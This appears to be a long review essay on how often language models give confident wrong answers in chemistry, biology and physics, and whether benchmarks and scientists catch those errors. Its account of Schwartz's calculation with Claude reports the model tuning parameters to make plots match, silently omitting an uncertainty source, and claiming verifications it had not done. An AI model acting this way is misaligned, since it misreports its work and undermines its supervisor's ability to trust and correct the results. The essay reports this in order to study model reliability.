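Exact matching can mark a reasonable mechanism wrong for dividing the steps differently from the reference. In one of Xu and Zhang's examples, hydroxide adds to a molecule with two neighbouring C=O groups, and a ring then migrates from one carbon to the next. The reference lists the migration and the proton transfer that follows as two steps, but the model combined them. The model's structure after the migration differs from the reference only in which oxygen carries the proton. Exact matching gives the model no credit for the migration, the most heavily weighted kind of step in this mechanism. The partial score could restore some of that credit, but neither score credits a correct intermediate with the wrong step type.

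FukuyamaBench avoids some of this by ignoring minor proton transfers, but extra steps still cause failures. After Dang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on worked mechanisms, it got 59% of the checkpoints right but matched fewer whole mechanisms than before, because it wrote too many intermediates. They acknowledge that exact matching may score plausible alternative routes too low.

A more serious problem arises when the reference route may itself be wrong for the reaction. Another of Xu and Zhang's cases starts with a tosylhydrazone, a compound that loses nitrogen gas and becomes an alkene when treated with base. The reference mechanism goes through a carbocation, a carbon with a positive charge. The model's mechanism instead removes a second proton from the starting material and goes through a carbanion, a carbon with a negative charge. According to the expert comments, the second deprotonation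 is implausible and the carbanion reverses the polarity of the reaction.

The model's route closely resembles the textbook mechanism of the Shapiro reaction, which uses a strong base. Carbocation routes are known for tosylhydrazones under other conditions, but the problem specifies only "base", not which base or solvent. The product also contains an intact three-membered ring beside the reacting carbon. Carbocations next to such rings tend to rearrange, so the product fits the model's route at least as well as it fits the reference route.

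To help decide between the carbanion and carbocation mechanisms, a chemist could add heavy water, which contains deuterium instead of ordinary hydrogen, after all the nitrogen has escaped. A surviving carbanion would pick up deuterium, while a carbocation would already have lost a proton to form the alkene. For many reactions, chemists still disagree about the mechanism or have evidence that fits more than one. An answer key that gives a single route for such a reaction has the same weakness as some of the disputed chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and a model that matches the key may only be repeating the textbook.

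### Confidence in a whole mechanism

The models in these tests had little opportunity to express doubt, so a wrong mechanism stated without hedges isn't necessarily a confident error. Xu and Zhang told the models to return only the list of steps, without explanatory text. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, graders gave credit only for explicit, checkable claims, so a vague or tentative structure could earn nothing.

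On FukuyamaBench's Set A, Gemini 3 Pro solved 22.3% of problems in a single attempt and 39.7% in at least one of eight attempts. It must therefore have given both right and wrong answers on at least 17% of the problems, where disagreement between attempts could have warned a user. For the roughly 60% of problems on which all eight attempts would fail, the scores do not show whether the wrong routes agreed with one another.

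Mechanisms also allow a test of confidence that short answers don't. Researchers could ask a model for its confidence in each step, assuming that the earlier ones are right, and for its confidence in the whole mechanism. If it gives 90% for each of six steps, its overall figure should be $0.9^6$, or about 53%. An overall figure of 90% would be inconsistent with the step figures, and researchers could detect this without knowing the true mechanism.

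## Tests of gene functions and biological pathways

Biologists describe how a cell works in terms of pathways, which are chains in which one molecule acts on the next. A wrong link in a pathway is harder to catch than a wrong step in a reaction mechanism because it doesn't break any rule that a program could check.

### What a pathway claim asserts

In the claim "CEBPA directly activates transcription of CSF3R", CEBPA is a protein that switches genes on, and CSF3R is a gene it controls. The claim also specifies a direction (CEBPA acts on CSF3R, not the reverse), a sign (activation, not repression) and a mode of action (direct, with no intermediate). It doesn't specify the cell type, which matters because CEBPA is active in both blood-forming and liver cells but controls different sets of genes in each.

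A model can get any of these parts wrong and still write a plausible sentence. For example, "CSK directly activates SRC" names two enzymes that do interact, but CSK inhibits SRC. No conservation law requires this, so checking the claim means finding an experiment or running one. An experiment that finds no effect rules out the link only in the cells and conditions tested.

### Random gene sets as a negative control

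Researchers can avoid this difficulty by asking a model what function a set of randomly picked genes shares, because the correct answer is "none". Biologists often ask the same question about lists of genes that an experiment has found to become active together. If the model also names a shared function for the random genes, it is probably inventing one.

Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, ran this test on five models from 2023. They took 100 gene sets from the Gene Ontology, a curated catalogue of gene functions, and made two altered versions of each, one with half of the genes replaced at random and one made up entirely of random genes. The models had to name the main process the genes shared and give a confidence score from 0 to 1. The prompt told them to answer "System of unrelated proteins" with a score of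 0 if they found no such process.

GPT-4 gave a confidence score of zero to 87% of the random gene sets and a score of at least 0.80 to 98% of the real ones. Gemini Pro and Mixtral gave random sets lower scores but were still falsely confident about them, and Llama 2's scores did not drop significantly. Enrichment analysis, the standard statistical method, looks for catalogued gene sets that overlap the tested set more than chance would explain. It found nothing significant in 85% of the random sets, which is similar to GPT-4's 87%.

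GPT-4 lowered its confidence on the half-random gene sets, while enrichment analysis usually still reported a function. Hu and colleagues therefore also call GPT-4 more conservative, but half of the genes in those sets share a function, so reporting it is not a mistake.

GPT-4's score partly measures how well the genes fit together, because the prompt told the models to consider what proportion of the genes took part in the process. It therefore differs slightly from the confidence models state on exams. The score was a poor guide to whether the name was right. In a larger test of 1,000 real sets, GPT-4's name matched the curated name or a broader version of it 73% of the time. If GPT-4 was as confident there as on the 100 sets, it gave about a quarter of the 1,000 sets a confident name that did not match.

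Some of those names may still be valid. For example, three genes catalogued under the growth of dendritic cells' branches are also critical to lymphocyte homing, the name GPT-4 proposed. But the test for a match was lenient. A name passed if it was closer in meaning to the curated term than to 95% of the catalogue's 11,943 terms, so nearly 600 other terms could have been closer.

### What the control is worth

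*Phantom Evidence*, a paper on false positives from generative AI, expresses the value of a control as a likelihood ratio. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) divides the chance of a positive result when the effect is real by the chance when it is not. For GPT-4's names, that gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{\Pr(\text{name} \mid \text{real set})}{\Pr(\text{name} \mid \text{random set})} \approx \frac{0.98}{0.13} \approx 7.5.$$

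If half of a laboratory's gene lists reflect a shared function, a list that GPT-4 names has about an 88% chance of reflecting one. If only one list in ten does, the chance falls to about 46%.

The control also has to go through the same selection as the real data. Suppose a biologist submits ten lists and follows up the one with the most convincing name. At a false-naming rate of 13%, ten random lists would yield at least one name about 75% of the time.

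Genes picked from the whole genome may also be too easy a control. *RegNetAgents* (2026) describes software that proposes regulators for a chosen group of genes and checks whether known cancer genes are unusually common among those regulators. In breast cancer data, random groups reached a median Z score of 3.2 to 3.4, which would normally look highly significant, compared with 4.72 for the genes of interest. The random groups scored this high because cancer genes are more common among regulators in general than in the genome as a whole. This is a network statistic rather than a language model's claim, but the same concern applies to testing language models. A model might correctly label 30 genes from across the genome as unrelated, yet invent a shared function for 30 unrelated genes that are all active in the liver.

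Hu and colleagues then gave GPT-4 a set of 300 gene lists from real experiments. It confidently named a function for 97 of the 260 lists for which enrichment analysis found no good match. Even if none of those 260 lists had a shared function, a false-naming rate of 13% would produce only about 34 names. Most of the 97 names therefore probably reflect real shared functions, unless GPT-4 is more likely to give false names to experimental lists than to random ones.

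Four scientists also checked 403 sentences from the explanations that GPT-4 wrote for 20 of these lists. They could verify every fact in 88% of the sentences within about ten minutes each, which leaves about two or three doubtful sentences per explanation. In one of these, GPT-4 wrote that the gene WDTC1 helps regulate cell division and cell death, but the gene's known role is in the formation of fat cells. An explanation can also reach a false conclusion when all its facts about individual genes are correct, because facts about 13 separate genes don't establish that the genes work together.

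### GeneAgent

GPT-4 wrote those explanations from memory. *GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds a step that checks the model's claims against databases. After GPT-4 names a gene set, GeneAgent splits the name and explanation into separate claims and queries up to 18 curated databases about the genes in each one. It labels each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, then revises its answer.

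GeneAgent found support for 84% of the claims it managed to check, refuted 8%, and left most of the others undecided. At least one claim lacked full support in 794 of the 1,106 gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its answer for 703 of those sets.

The before-and-after results depend heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed functions that did not match enrichment analysis (56 gene sets) | 44.0% | 19.3% |
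| Names outside the closest 10% of candidate terms (1,106 gene sets) | 25.5% | 23.1% |

The large apparent reduction in invented functions in the first row comes from a partly circular comparison. The tool g:Profiler supplied the accepted answers and is also one of the four services that GeneAgent consults. The researchers blocked it for the Gene Ontology sets but describe no such block for these 56, so some of the improvement may come from copying the tool's output. The second row avoids most of this problem, and the gain there was only 2.4 percentage points.

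Human reviewers judged 92% of GeneAgent's decisions on 132 claims to be correct, based on whether each decision followed from the evidence GeneAgent had retrieved. A reviewer could therefore have counted the rejection of a true claim as correct if the claim was missing from the databases. Wang and colleagues report that GeneAgent does sometimes reject the right name because its databases are incomplete.

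All 1,106 gene sets had a curated name, so the test cannot show whether checking claims stops a model from giving names to random sets. *Gene-R1* (2025), a later system built on smaller models, also scores each name by its similarity to a curated one. This kind of score gives no credit for recognising that a set has no shared function.

### When models answer and when they abstain

There is less evidence on newer models in biology than in physics or chemistry. QFT-Bench covers models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol, and chemists can check a proposed mechanism one intermediate at a time. The most informative biology results come from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of those results involve random gene sets.

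Textbook biology is no longer very difficult for language models. Zhao and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash scored 428 out of 453 on the 2023 International Biology Olympiad, whose human winner scored 395.4. LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse released in 2024, is closer to laboratory work. Its multiple-choice questions cover tasks such as looking up database entries, finding faults in protocols and manipulating DNA sequences. A model can abstain from any question by choosing the option for insufficient information.

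*EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), which presents a literature search tool for AI systems, compares models on four LAB-Bench categories. The table gives averages without the tool. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and the final one subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| | Answered | Right when answering | Right, all questions | Wrong, all questions | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
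| Human experts | 88.0% | 83.0% | 73.2% | 14.8% | 58.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.7% | 59.6% | 35.1% | 21.6% | 13.5 |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 49.0% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.9% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 35.4% | 15.1 |

GPT-5.4 answered 15 percentage points more of the questions correctly than GPT-4o, but it gave just as many wrong answers because it abstained less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores almost as high as GPT-5.4 after subtracting a point for each wrong answer.

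The database questions show most clearly that newer models had not simply become more cautious about what they could not look up. Without access to the databases, a model can often do no better than abstain. GPT-4o answered 47% of these questions and got 27% of the total wrong, while GPT-5.4 answered 74% and got 37% of the total wrong.

GPT-5.4 did worse when it had to write the answer itself. *EMBL AI Librarian* gave it 91 questions about details that appear only in the full text of particular papers. The model could abstain, but without a search tool it answered every question and got 17.6% right. Models may abstain more readily than they did here when abstaining is listed as an answer choice, as it was in LAB-Bench. Yang and Wang's mechanics experiment also suggested this, but the questions in LAB-Bench were different too.

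*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require a written answer. Accuracy was 26 to 46 points lower than on the original, depending on the model and type of task. Database questions were among the hardest, even when models could use search and code. The main results report only accuracy, so they do not show how often the models abstained. For protocols with a planted mistake, the prompt asks for a single error because models tend to suggest several. This makes grading easier but removes one way for a model to show that it is unsure.

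### Invented genes and false links

The easiest fabrications to catch are genes that are not in the data. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave three chatbots a table and asked them to rank genes from it. ChatGPT and Gemini returned only genes from the table, while Claude returned 20 identifiers per run that were not in it. These looked like real identifiers and recurred from run to run, but a simple comparison with the table exposed them. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) included questions about gene synonyms and chromosome locations for which the correct option was "no right answer". Larger and newer models chose it more often, but their success varied between the two kinds of question.

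False links between real genes are harder to test. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected true and false claims from expert-curated databases. Models could support a claim, refute it or answer "uncertain". The table covers 101 claims about one protein acting on another and 305 about signalling molecules and their receptors. Answers not shown in the table were "uncertain".

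| Model and evidence | Protein claims: right | Protein claims: wrong | Receptor claims: right | Receptor claims: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 63% | 11% | 53% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, five abstracts | 66% | 24% | 48% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from memory | 59% | 15% | 57% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, five abstracts | 64% | 30% | 51% | 45% |

Both models, answering from memory, chose "uncertain" on about a quarter of the claims. When Sonnet gave a verdict, it was right about 85% of the time on protein claims and 71% on receptor claims. Always answering "refute" on the protein claims or "support" on the receptor claims would be right about 60% of the time, so the models' knowledge of receptors added little accuracy.

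Giving the models five abstracts from a literature search roughly doubled their wrong verdicts. Ai and colleagues trace this to claims that the models refuted for lack of explicit support. A handful of abstracts will often omit a true interaction, so "uncertain" would have been the better answer. Ai and colleagues' own system, which searches in several rounds, was right on about 80% of both groups. They did not ask the models for a numerical confidence, so it is unknown how sure the models were of the false refutations.

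### Databases as answer keys

Researchers make the same mistake as those models if they assume that every link missing from a database is made up. Some real links are missing because curators can record only published findings and need time to read them. *BIOME-Bench* (2025), a test of pathway explanations, has an even narrower answer key. It mostly ties each pathway to a single paper, so a model could lose marks for a correct explanation from another paper.

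The true receptor claims are 184 interactions that ConnectomeDB, a database of signalling molecules and their receptors, added in its 2025 release, each with at least two supporting publications. The false ones are 121 interactions from the 2020 release that its curators later rejected. An answer key based on the 2020 release would therefore have been wrong on all 305 claims. The researchers chose these claims because their status had changed, so the claims can't be used to estimate the database's overall error rate.

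Even the newer labels differ in strength. Some of the false protein claims reverse the sign of a confirmed interaction, as with CSK and SRC, so evidence contradicts them. Others are links that curators removed, perhaps because the evidence was too weak. For those, "uncertain" may be an accurate answer, but a model gets no credit for it.

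## Whether scientists notice the errors

A scientist who asks a model a question usually has to judge the answer right away. Evidence on how well people do this comes from experiments with planted errors, experts who grade answers in their own field, and scientists' accounts of using models in research. The largest recent experiments tested the general public, and the scientists' accounts cover only a few projects.

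### Why outsiders cannot check the answers

On GPQA, a graduate-level science exam from 2023, people who had or were working towards a PhD in a question's field got about 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got about 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

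Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, because a reader who could not derive a formula may still be able to test it in a simple case. But on questions like these, effort and a search engine did not make up for a lack of training. A biologist who received a confident answer about quantum mechanics would have had little basis for rejecting it.

Specialists also make mistakes, so their disagreement with a strong model is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a specialist gets 65% of research-level science questions right, a model gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 40% of the questions, and the model will be right in 78% of those cases.

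### Experiments with wrong advice

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 online participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Some participants could get an answer from a language model, and everyone could decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered the questions incorrectly.

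In the last of the five experiments, the model's answer appeared automatically. Half the participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. The table gives the results, with the wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, no money at stake | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Advice shown, no money at stake | 7% | 92% | 1% |
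| No advice, money at stake | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| Advice shown, money at stake | 14% | 79% | 7% |

The fall in right answers from 27% to 7% cannot be explained by people who would otherwise have declined to answer, because replacing "I don't know" with a guess can only add right answers. At least 20 of every 27 right answers must have disappeared because people followed the model instead of their own memory or judgement. Financial incentives helped a little, but under the payment rule, participants who saw advice would still have lost about 39 cents each over the six questions, compared with four cents for those who didn't see it.

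One experiment also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, those without advice averaged 29.6 in confidence and got 28% right, while those who could consult the model averaged 75.9 and got 10% right. The often-quoted result, that accuracy falls from 27% to 9% while confidence rises from 30 to 76, combines this experiment's confidence ratings with accuracy pooled over several experiments.

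These experiments do not measure how often AI advice misleads people, because the researchers designed the questions to produce errors. They report that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. The experiments also cannot show whether participants could tell good advice from bad, because no condition had mostly correct advice. Someone who gets 27% right alone would do better by following any adviser who is right more often.

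The results apply to scientists only in part. A physicist can test an answer against a limiting case and a chemist can count atoms, while a viewer who has forgotten the colour of a uniform has no way to work it out. But a scientist who asks about an obscure measurement outside their own work is in much the same position as the film viewers. Marcoccia and colleagues expect the effect to occur in any subject where a model readily gives a confident answer, but they tested only films.

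People may also skip a check that is available. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos they could watch. In the last round, the researchers silently replaced a helpful assistant with one that gave wrong answers. In that round, participants who had not watched the relevant part of the video gave 45% of the answers on short videos and 60% on long ones. They got only about 20% right but were about as confident as they had been with the helpful assistant. They had just seen the assistant do well, as a scientist might have after a month of correct answers.

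### How stated confidence affects the reader

An overconfident AI adviser can make people more accurate. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers made an AI adviser state more confidence than its accuracy justified. People used the advice more, and their accuracy and confidence rose. The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, and the gains were larger where it was more accurate. Following advice more often helps when the adviser is right more often than the person, so the same exaggeration would do harm on questions where the model is usually wrong.

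People's confidence is a poor sign that AI advice has helped them. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), participants judged 40 claims before and after receiving AI advice in several rhetorical styles. Their confidence rose with every style, including those that did not improve their accuracy. People can also be overconfident without advice. The materials for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) include 30 two-option questions on which people averaged 47% accuracy and 64.3% confidence. This gap partly reflects the researchers' choice of questions that people found hard, as with the questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

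### What a test of scientists would need to measure

An experiment on scientists would need to report both how many wrong answers they catch and how many right answers they reject. Let $w$ be the share of a model's answers that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong answers that the scientist catches, and $f$ the share of right answers that the scientist rejects by mistake. Among the answers that the scientist accepts, the share that are wrong is

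$$\frac{w(1-d)}{w(1-d)+(1-w)(1-f)}.$$

The table assumes that a scientist catches 70% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones.

| Model's answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 13% |
| 20% | 8% | 36% |
| 5% | 2% | 73% |

As the model improves, fewer errors get through, but most of the scientist's objections become mistaken. A scientist who learns this may reasonably start to object less often. The remaining errors may also be harder to notice, since the strongest models rarely choose the wrong theory and more often miss a convention or a special case. If the scientist caught only 20% of the errors made by the model in the last row, about 4.5% of the accepted answers would be wrong instead of 2%.

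Scientists may also miss errors because checking an answer is slow. The scientists who checked GPT-4's explanations of gene lists for Hu and colleagues allowed about ten minutes for each sentence. An average explanation had about 20 sentences, so a full check could take more than three hours. A researcher who asked the model to save time is unlikely to spend that long on the answer.

### Experts who grade answers in their own field

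Graders who are told to look for errors and given a reference answer are better placed to find them than an ordinary user, but they still often disagree. Ansari and colleagues had physicists audit questions in their own subfields, yet pairs of auditors disagreed about more than a quarter of the HLE physics questions that both had checked. The exam's original expert reviewers had approved the same questions, including many that the auditors later found faulty.

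Ansari and colleagues did the audit partly because physicists reported that models worked well in practice, while exam scores suggested that they did not. On closed questions, the physicists' impression was closer to the truth. Users can still overrate a model, however, because they remember an answer as good when they miss its error. A grader with a reference answer can catch some of these errors, but original research has no reference answer.

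### Matthew Schwartz's calculation with Claude

*Vibe physics* describes how Schwartz, a Harvard professor and expert in quantum field theory, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. He limited himself to text instructions, without editing files or pasting in his own calculations.

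The problem concerns the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. The usual approximations fail at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and Schwartz wanted a corrected prediction there. After three days, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, and the plots matched what he expected.

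When he read the draft closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree instead of looking for the cause of the disagreement. One plot was supposed to show the uncertainty from three sources, but Claude had left out one that it judged too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked the way a physicist would hope, which made the fault harder to see.

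The most serious error was in the factorisation formula, which splits the prediction into separately calculable parts, such as one for the jets of particles and one for low-energy radiation. All the later results depended on it. Claude had taken part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not spot this at first, because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. He then told Claude that this part was wrong and to derive a new function for the jets from first principles. Claude did so and corrected the results.

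Asking Claude to check its own work did little to catch errors. At one stage, Schwartz asked it to look again and it found no further mistakes, although the central formula was still wrong. It also wrote that it had verified results when it had not, and produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In another part of the calculation, the draft stated, without deriving it, that low-energy radiation changes the C-parameter in proportion to the radiation's energy. When Schwartz told Claude to start from scratch, it concluded that the change depended on the square of a momentum instead.

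Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations, and they caught some of the errors. He regarded agreement among all three models as a good sign, but he found a few places where all three had missed terms. One involved the constant log(4π), which appears alongside infinite terms in calculations of this kind. The paper's convention removes the constant along with the infinities, but none of the models could work out how to remove it.

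Even with about a week spent getting the results right, the project took Schwartz two weeks with Claude. He estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI. He considers the final paper a valuable contribution and takes full responsibility for it. His account was published by Anthropic, which makes Claude and has an interest in the favourable conclusion, though Schwartz describes the errors openly. A less experienced physicist might have accepted the wrong formula that Schwartz himself did not catch at first.

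### The dispute over Stephen Hsu's paper

Schwartz found the main error before publication, whereas other physicists objected to Stephen Hsu's paper after it was published. Hsu reports in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that the main idea of the paper, which appeared in the journal *Physics Letters B*, came from GPT-5. He had been testing models on his 2014 paper about nonlinear quantum mechanics when GPT-5 suggested a new way to examine such theories and wrote down the central equations. He then had separate copies of GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max propose and check each step. In the acknowledgements of the *Physics Letters B* paper, he gives the models a smaller role, mainly checking results, formatting and exploring related work.

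In ordinary quantum mechanics, the operator that determines how a system changes, called the Hamiltonian, does not depend on the system's current state, but in nonlinear theories it can. In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear theory that leads to terms of the form $\lambda\langle O\rangle O$, where $O$ is a measurable quantity, $\langle O\rangle$ is its average in the current state and $\lambda$ sets the term's strength.

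Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asks whether such terms are compatible with relativity. Relativity allows many ways of dividing spacetime into successive moments, and predictions must not depend on the choice. Take two points $x$ and $y$ that no light signal can connect. Moving time slightly forward at $x$ and then at $y$ must give the same state $\Psi$ as doing so in the opposite order:

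$$\left[\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(x)},\frac{\delta}{\delta\sigma(y)}\right]\Psi = 0.$$

Each $\delta/\delta\sigma$ is the rate of change when time moves forward at one point, and the bracket is the difference between applying them in one order and in the other. Hsu concluded that nonlinear theories violate this condition.

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, also missed the main fault at first. In the original version of his blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he objected that physicists had known the answer for 35 years but did not doubt the mathematics. On 7 December 2025 he added that, on closer inspection, the criterion tested the wrong property.

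*Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (Oppenheim, 2025) makes the case by comparing linear and nonlinear theories. A local Hamiltonian is a sum of terms that each involve only one point in space, while a nonlocal one directly links distant points.

| Hamiltonian | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes the test | Passes the test |
| Nonlocal | Fails the test | Fails the test |

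The outcome depends only on the row, so the test detects nonlocality but not nonlinearity. Weinberg's term is local and passes, although it conflicts with relativity for another reason. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles whose spins are always opposite, and Bob's Hamiltonian contains the term $\lambda\langle Z\rangle Z$, where $Z$ is $+1$ for spin up and $-1$ for spin down. Before any measurement, $\langle Z\rangle$ is zero and the term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds it spin up, Bob's is spin down, so $\langle Z\rangle$ becomes $-1$ and the term immediately becomes $-\lambda Z$, however far away Bob is. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had identified this problem by 1991. GPT-5's criterion does not detect the problem because it leaves out entanglement and measurement.

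Hsu's paper does acknowledge that Weinberg's term passes the test if operators at distant points commute, meaning that the order in which they act makes no difference. He argues that nonlinear evolution eventually destroys this property. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, rejects that step. The evolution operator depends on the state, but once the state is given, it is an ordinary unitary operator and preserves the order-independence of other operators. Diósi then gives a short proof that the local theory passes. Moving time forward at $y$ changes the average of $O$ at $x$ by an amount proportional to

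$$\langle[\mathcal{H}(y),O(x)]\rangle = 0,$$

where $\mathcal{H}(y)$ is the Hamiltonian's contribution at $y$. The expression is zero because operators at such distant points commute, so the nonlinear term adds nothing that could break the condition.

Oppenheim concludes that Weinberg's term violates relativity, whereas Diósi argues that the theory remains covariant, meaning that its equation does not depend on how one slices spacetime, even though measurements on entangled particles could send signals faster than light. In Diósi's view, Hsu mistakenly inferred a loss of covariance from a loss of causality. Both critics reject the claim that nonlinearity itself makes a theory fail Hsu's test.

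Kajuri is more favourable in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He agrees with Oppenheim about what the criterion detects, but considers GPT-5's idea neat and thinks it might help rule out David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran's nonlinear theory, whose nonlocality is less obvious. He also raises an objection that the other two do not. In the late 1990s, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that quantum fields cannot, in general, evolve between arbitrary slices of spacetime in the usual mathematical framework, which casts doubt on the equation the paper starts from.

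Hsu answered both blog posts in their comments. He told Oppenheim that the Kaplan–Rajendran theory fails the new conditions, so they might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, and that the question deserved a closer look in field theory. He told Kajuri that Torre and Varadarajan's result concerns evolution between widely separated slices, while his own condition concerns tiny steps. Neither answer shows that the criterion detects nonlinearity in a local theory. By November 2026, *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) had described as rebutted an argument that nonlinear theories typically fail this condition, and had given locality as the true criterion.

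The published record does not settle how much of the fault lies with GPT-5. According to Kajuri, Hsu had already pointed the model towards the wavefunction of the whole field, and it is unclear who wrote the argument about operators that stop commuting. The criterion may also be correct but applied to the wrong question. An error of that kind is hard to catch by checking the equations one at a time, whether a person or an automatic checker does it.

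The paper passed Hsu's own checks, those of the models he used, and the journal's peer review. Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review it, and none found the error until he pointed them towards it. GPT-5.1's response then called his challenge "exactly the right one". The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that Hsu himself had warned of this danger, comparing AI to a brilliant but unreliable genius whose mistakes even experts can miss.

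### Errors that nobody caught

These two cases show that experts can miss a model's errors, but not how often they do. Suppose that scientists publish 1,000 papers with AI help in a year, and that readers find serious AI errors in ten of them. The share of papers with such an error is 1% if readers catch every one, but 20% if they catch only one in twenty. Case reports give the number of errors found, but not the number of papers written with AI help or the share of errors that readers catch.

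The cases are also unusual. Schwartz wrote his account as a test of what Claude could do and read the work with that in mind. Hsu announced that an AI had supplied his main idea, and OpenAI executives publicised the paper, which attracted readers looking for faults. A routine paper whose author never mentions using a model would attract much less scrutiny. Successful projects with few errors may also go unreported, so the bias could run in either direction.

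Errors that nobody recognises are missing from the other evidence too. In an experiment, the researchers must know in advance which answers are wrong, so they cannot include an error they would miss themselves. When experts grade answers, they mark a wrong answer as right if none of them notices the error.

Two independent reviews can give a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose one physicist finds eight errors in a long derivation, another finds six, and four appear on both lists. The second physicist found half of the first one's errors, so they probably found about half of all the errors, which implies a total of

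$$\frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12.$$

The two lists contain ten different errors, so about two remain. The estimate assumes the reviewers work independently and all the errors are equally easy to find. If some are hard for everyone, the estimate is too low. Using models as reviewers would make the underestimate worse if they miss the same errors, as the three models did with the log(4π) term in Schwartz's calculation.

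Researchers could also take a set of sound derivations, copy known errors, such as a formula carried over from another physical system, into some of them, and give them all to specialists without saying which ones contain errors. This would measure how often specialists catch these kinds of error, how long they take, and how often they object to sound work. Researchers could also show half of the specialists a stated confidence of 95% and the other half no number, to test whether the model's confidence makes specialists less likely to find the errors.

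## Comparisons with and without search and code

A scientist who lacks the time or training to check a model's answer can have the model do some of the checking by giving it a search engine or letting it run code. These tools usually raise accuracy, but they can also change how often the model answers and how confident it is when wrong, so higher accuracy doesn't guarantee fewer confident errors.

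### Three effects of a tool

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions without search and then with it.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 40 |
| Declined to answer | 40 | 0 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong answers at 80% confidence or higher | 10 | 30 |

With search and code, the model's accuracy doubles, and a smaller share of the answers it gives is wrong. But it gives ten more wrong answers because it no longer declines any question, and it makes three times as many confident errors.

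Search or code can raise a model's average confidence in its wrong answers without making it more confident in any answer. Suppose a model without a tool gets 20 questions wrong, ten at 50% confidence and ten at 90%. If the tool corrects only the ten answers given at 50%, the average confidence for the remaining errors rises from 70% to 90%. A fair comparison therefore needs to use questions that the model gets wrong both with and without the tool.

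### Search raised confidence in wrong answers and code lowered it

A pilot study in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with three billion parameters, without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning in how to use the tool. The tool was search for general-knowledge questions (NQ and HotpotQA) and Python for mathematics problems (AIME and MATH-500). The confidence figures below cover only questions the model got wrong in all three settings.

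| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: none → prompted → trained | Confidence when wrong: none → prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 87.9% → 90.1% → 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 85.9% → 91.1% → 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 96.8% → 91.5% → 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7% → 5.8% → 19.8% | 96.8% → 90.4% → 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 97.1% → 91.3% → 89.0% |

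Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the tools. Faulty code often produces an error message, which signals a mistake. A search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question, and the model may treat having searched as having checked its answer. If this explanation is right, confidence should drop mainly on questions where the code crashed, and an empty search result should lower it too. The averages in the table don't show whether either prediction holds.

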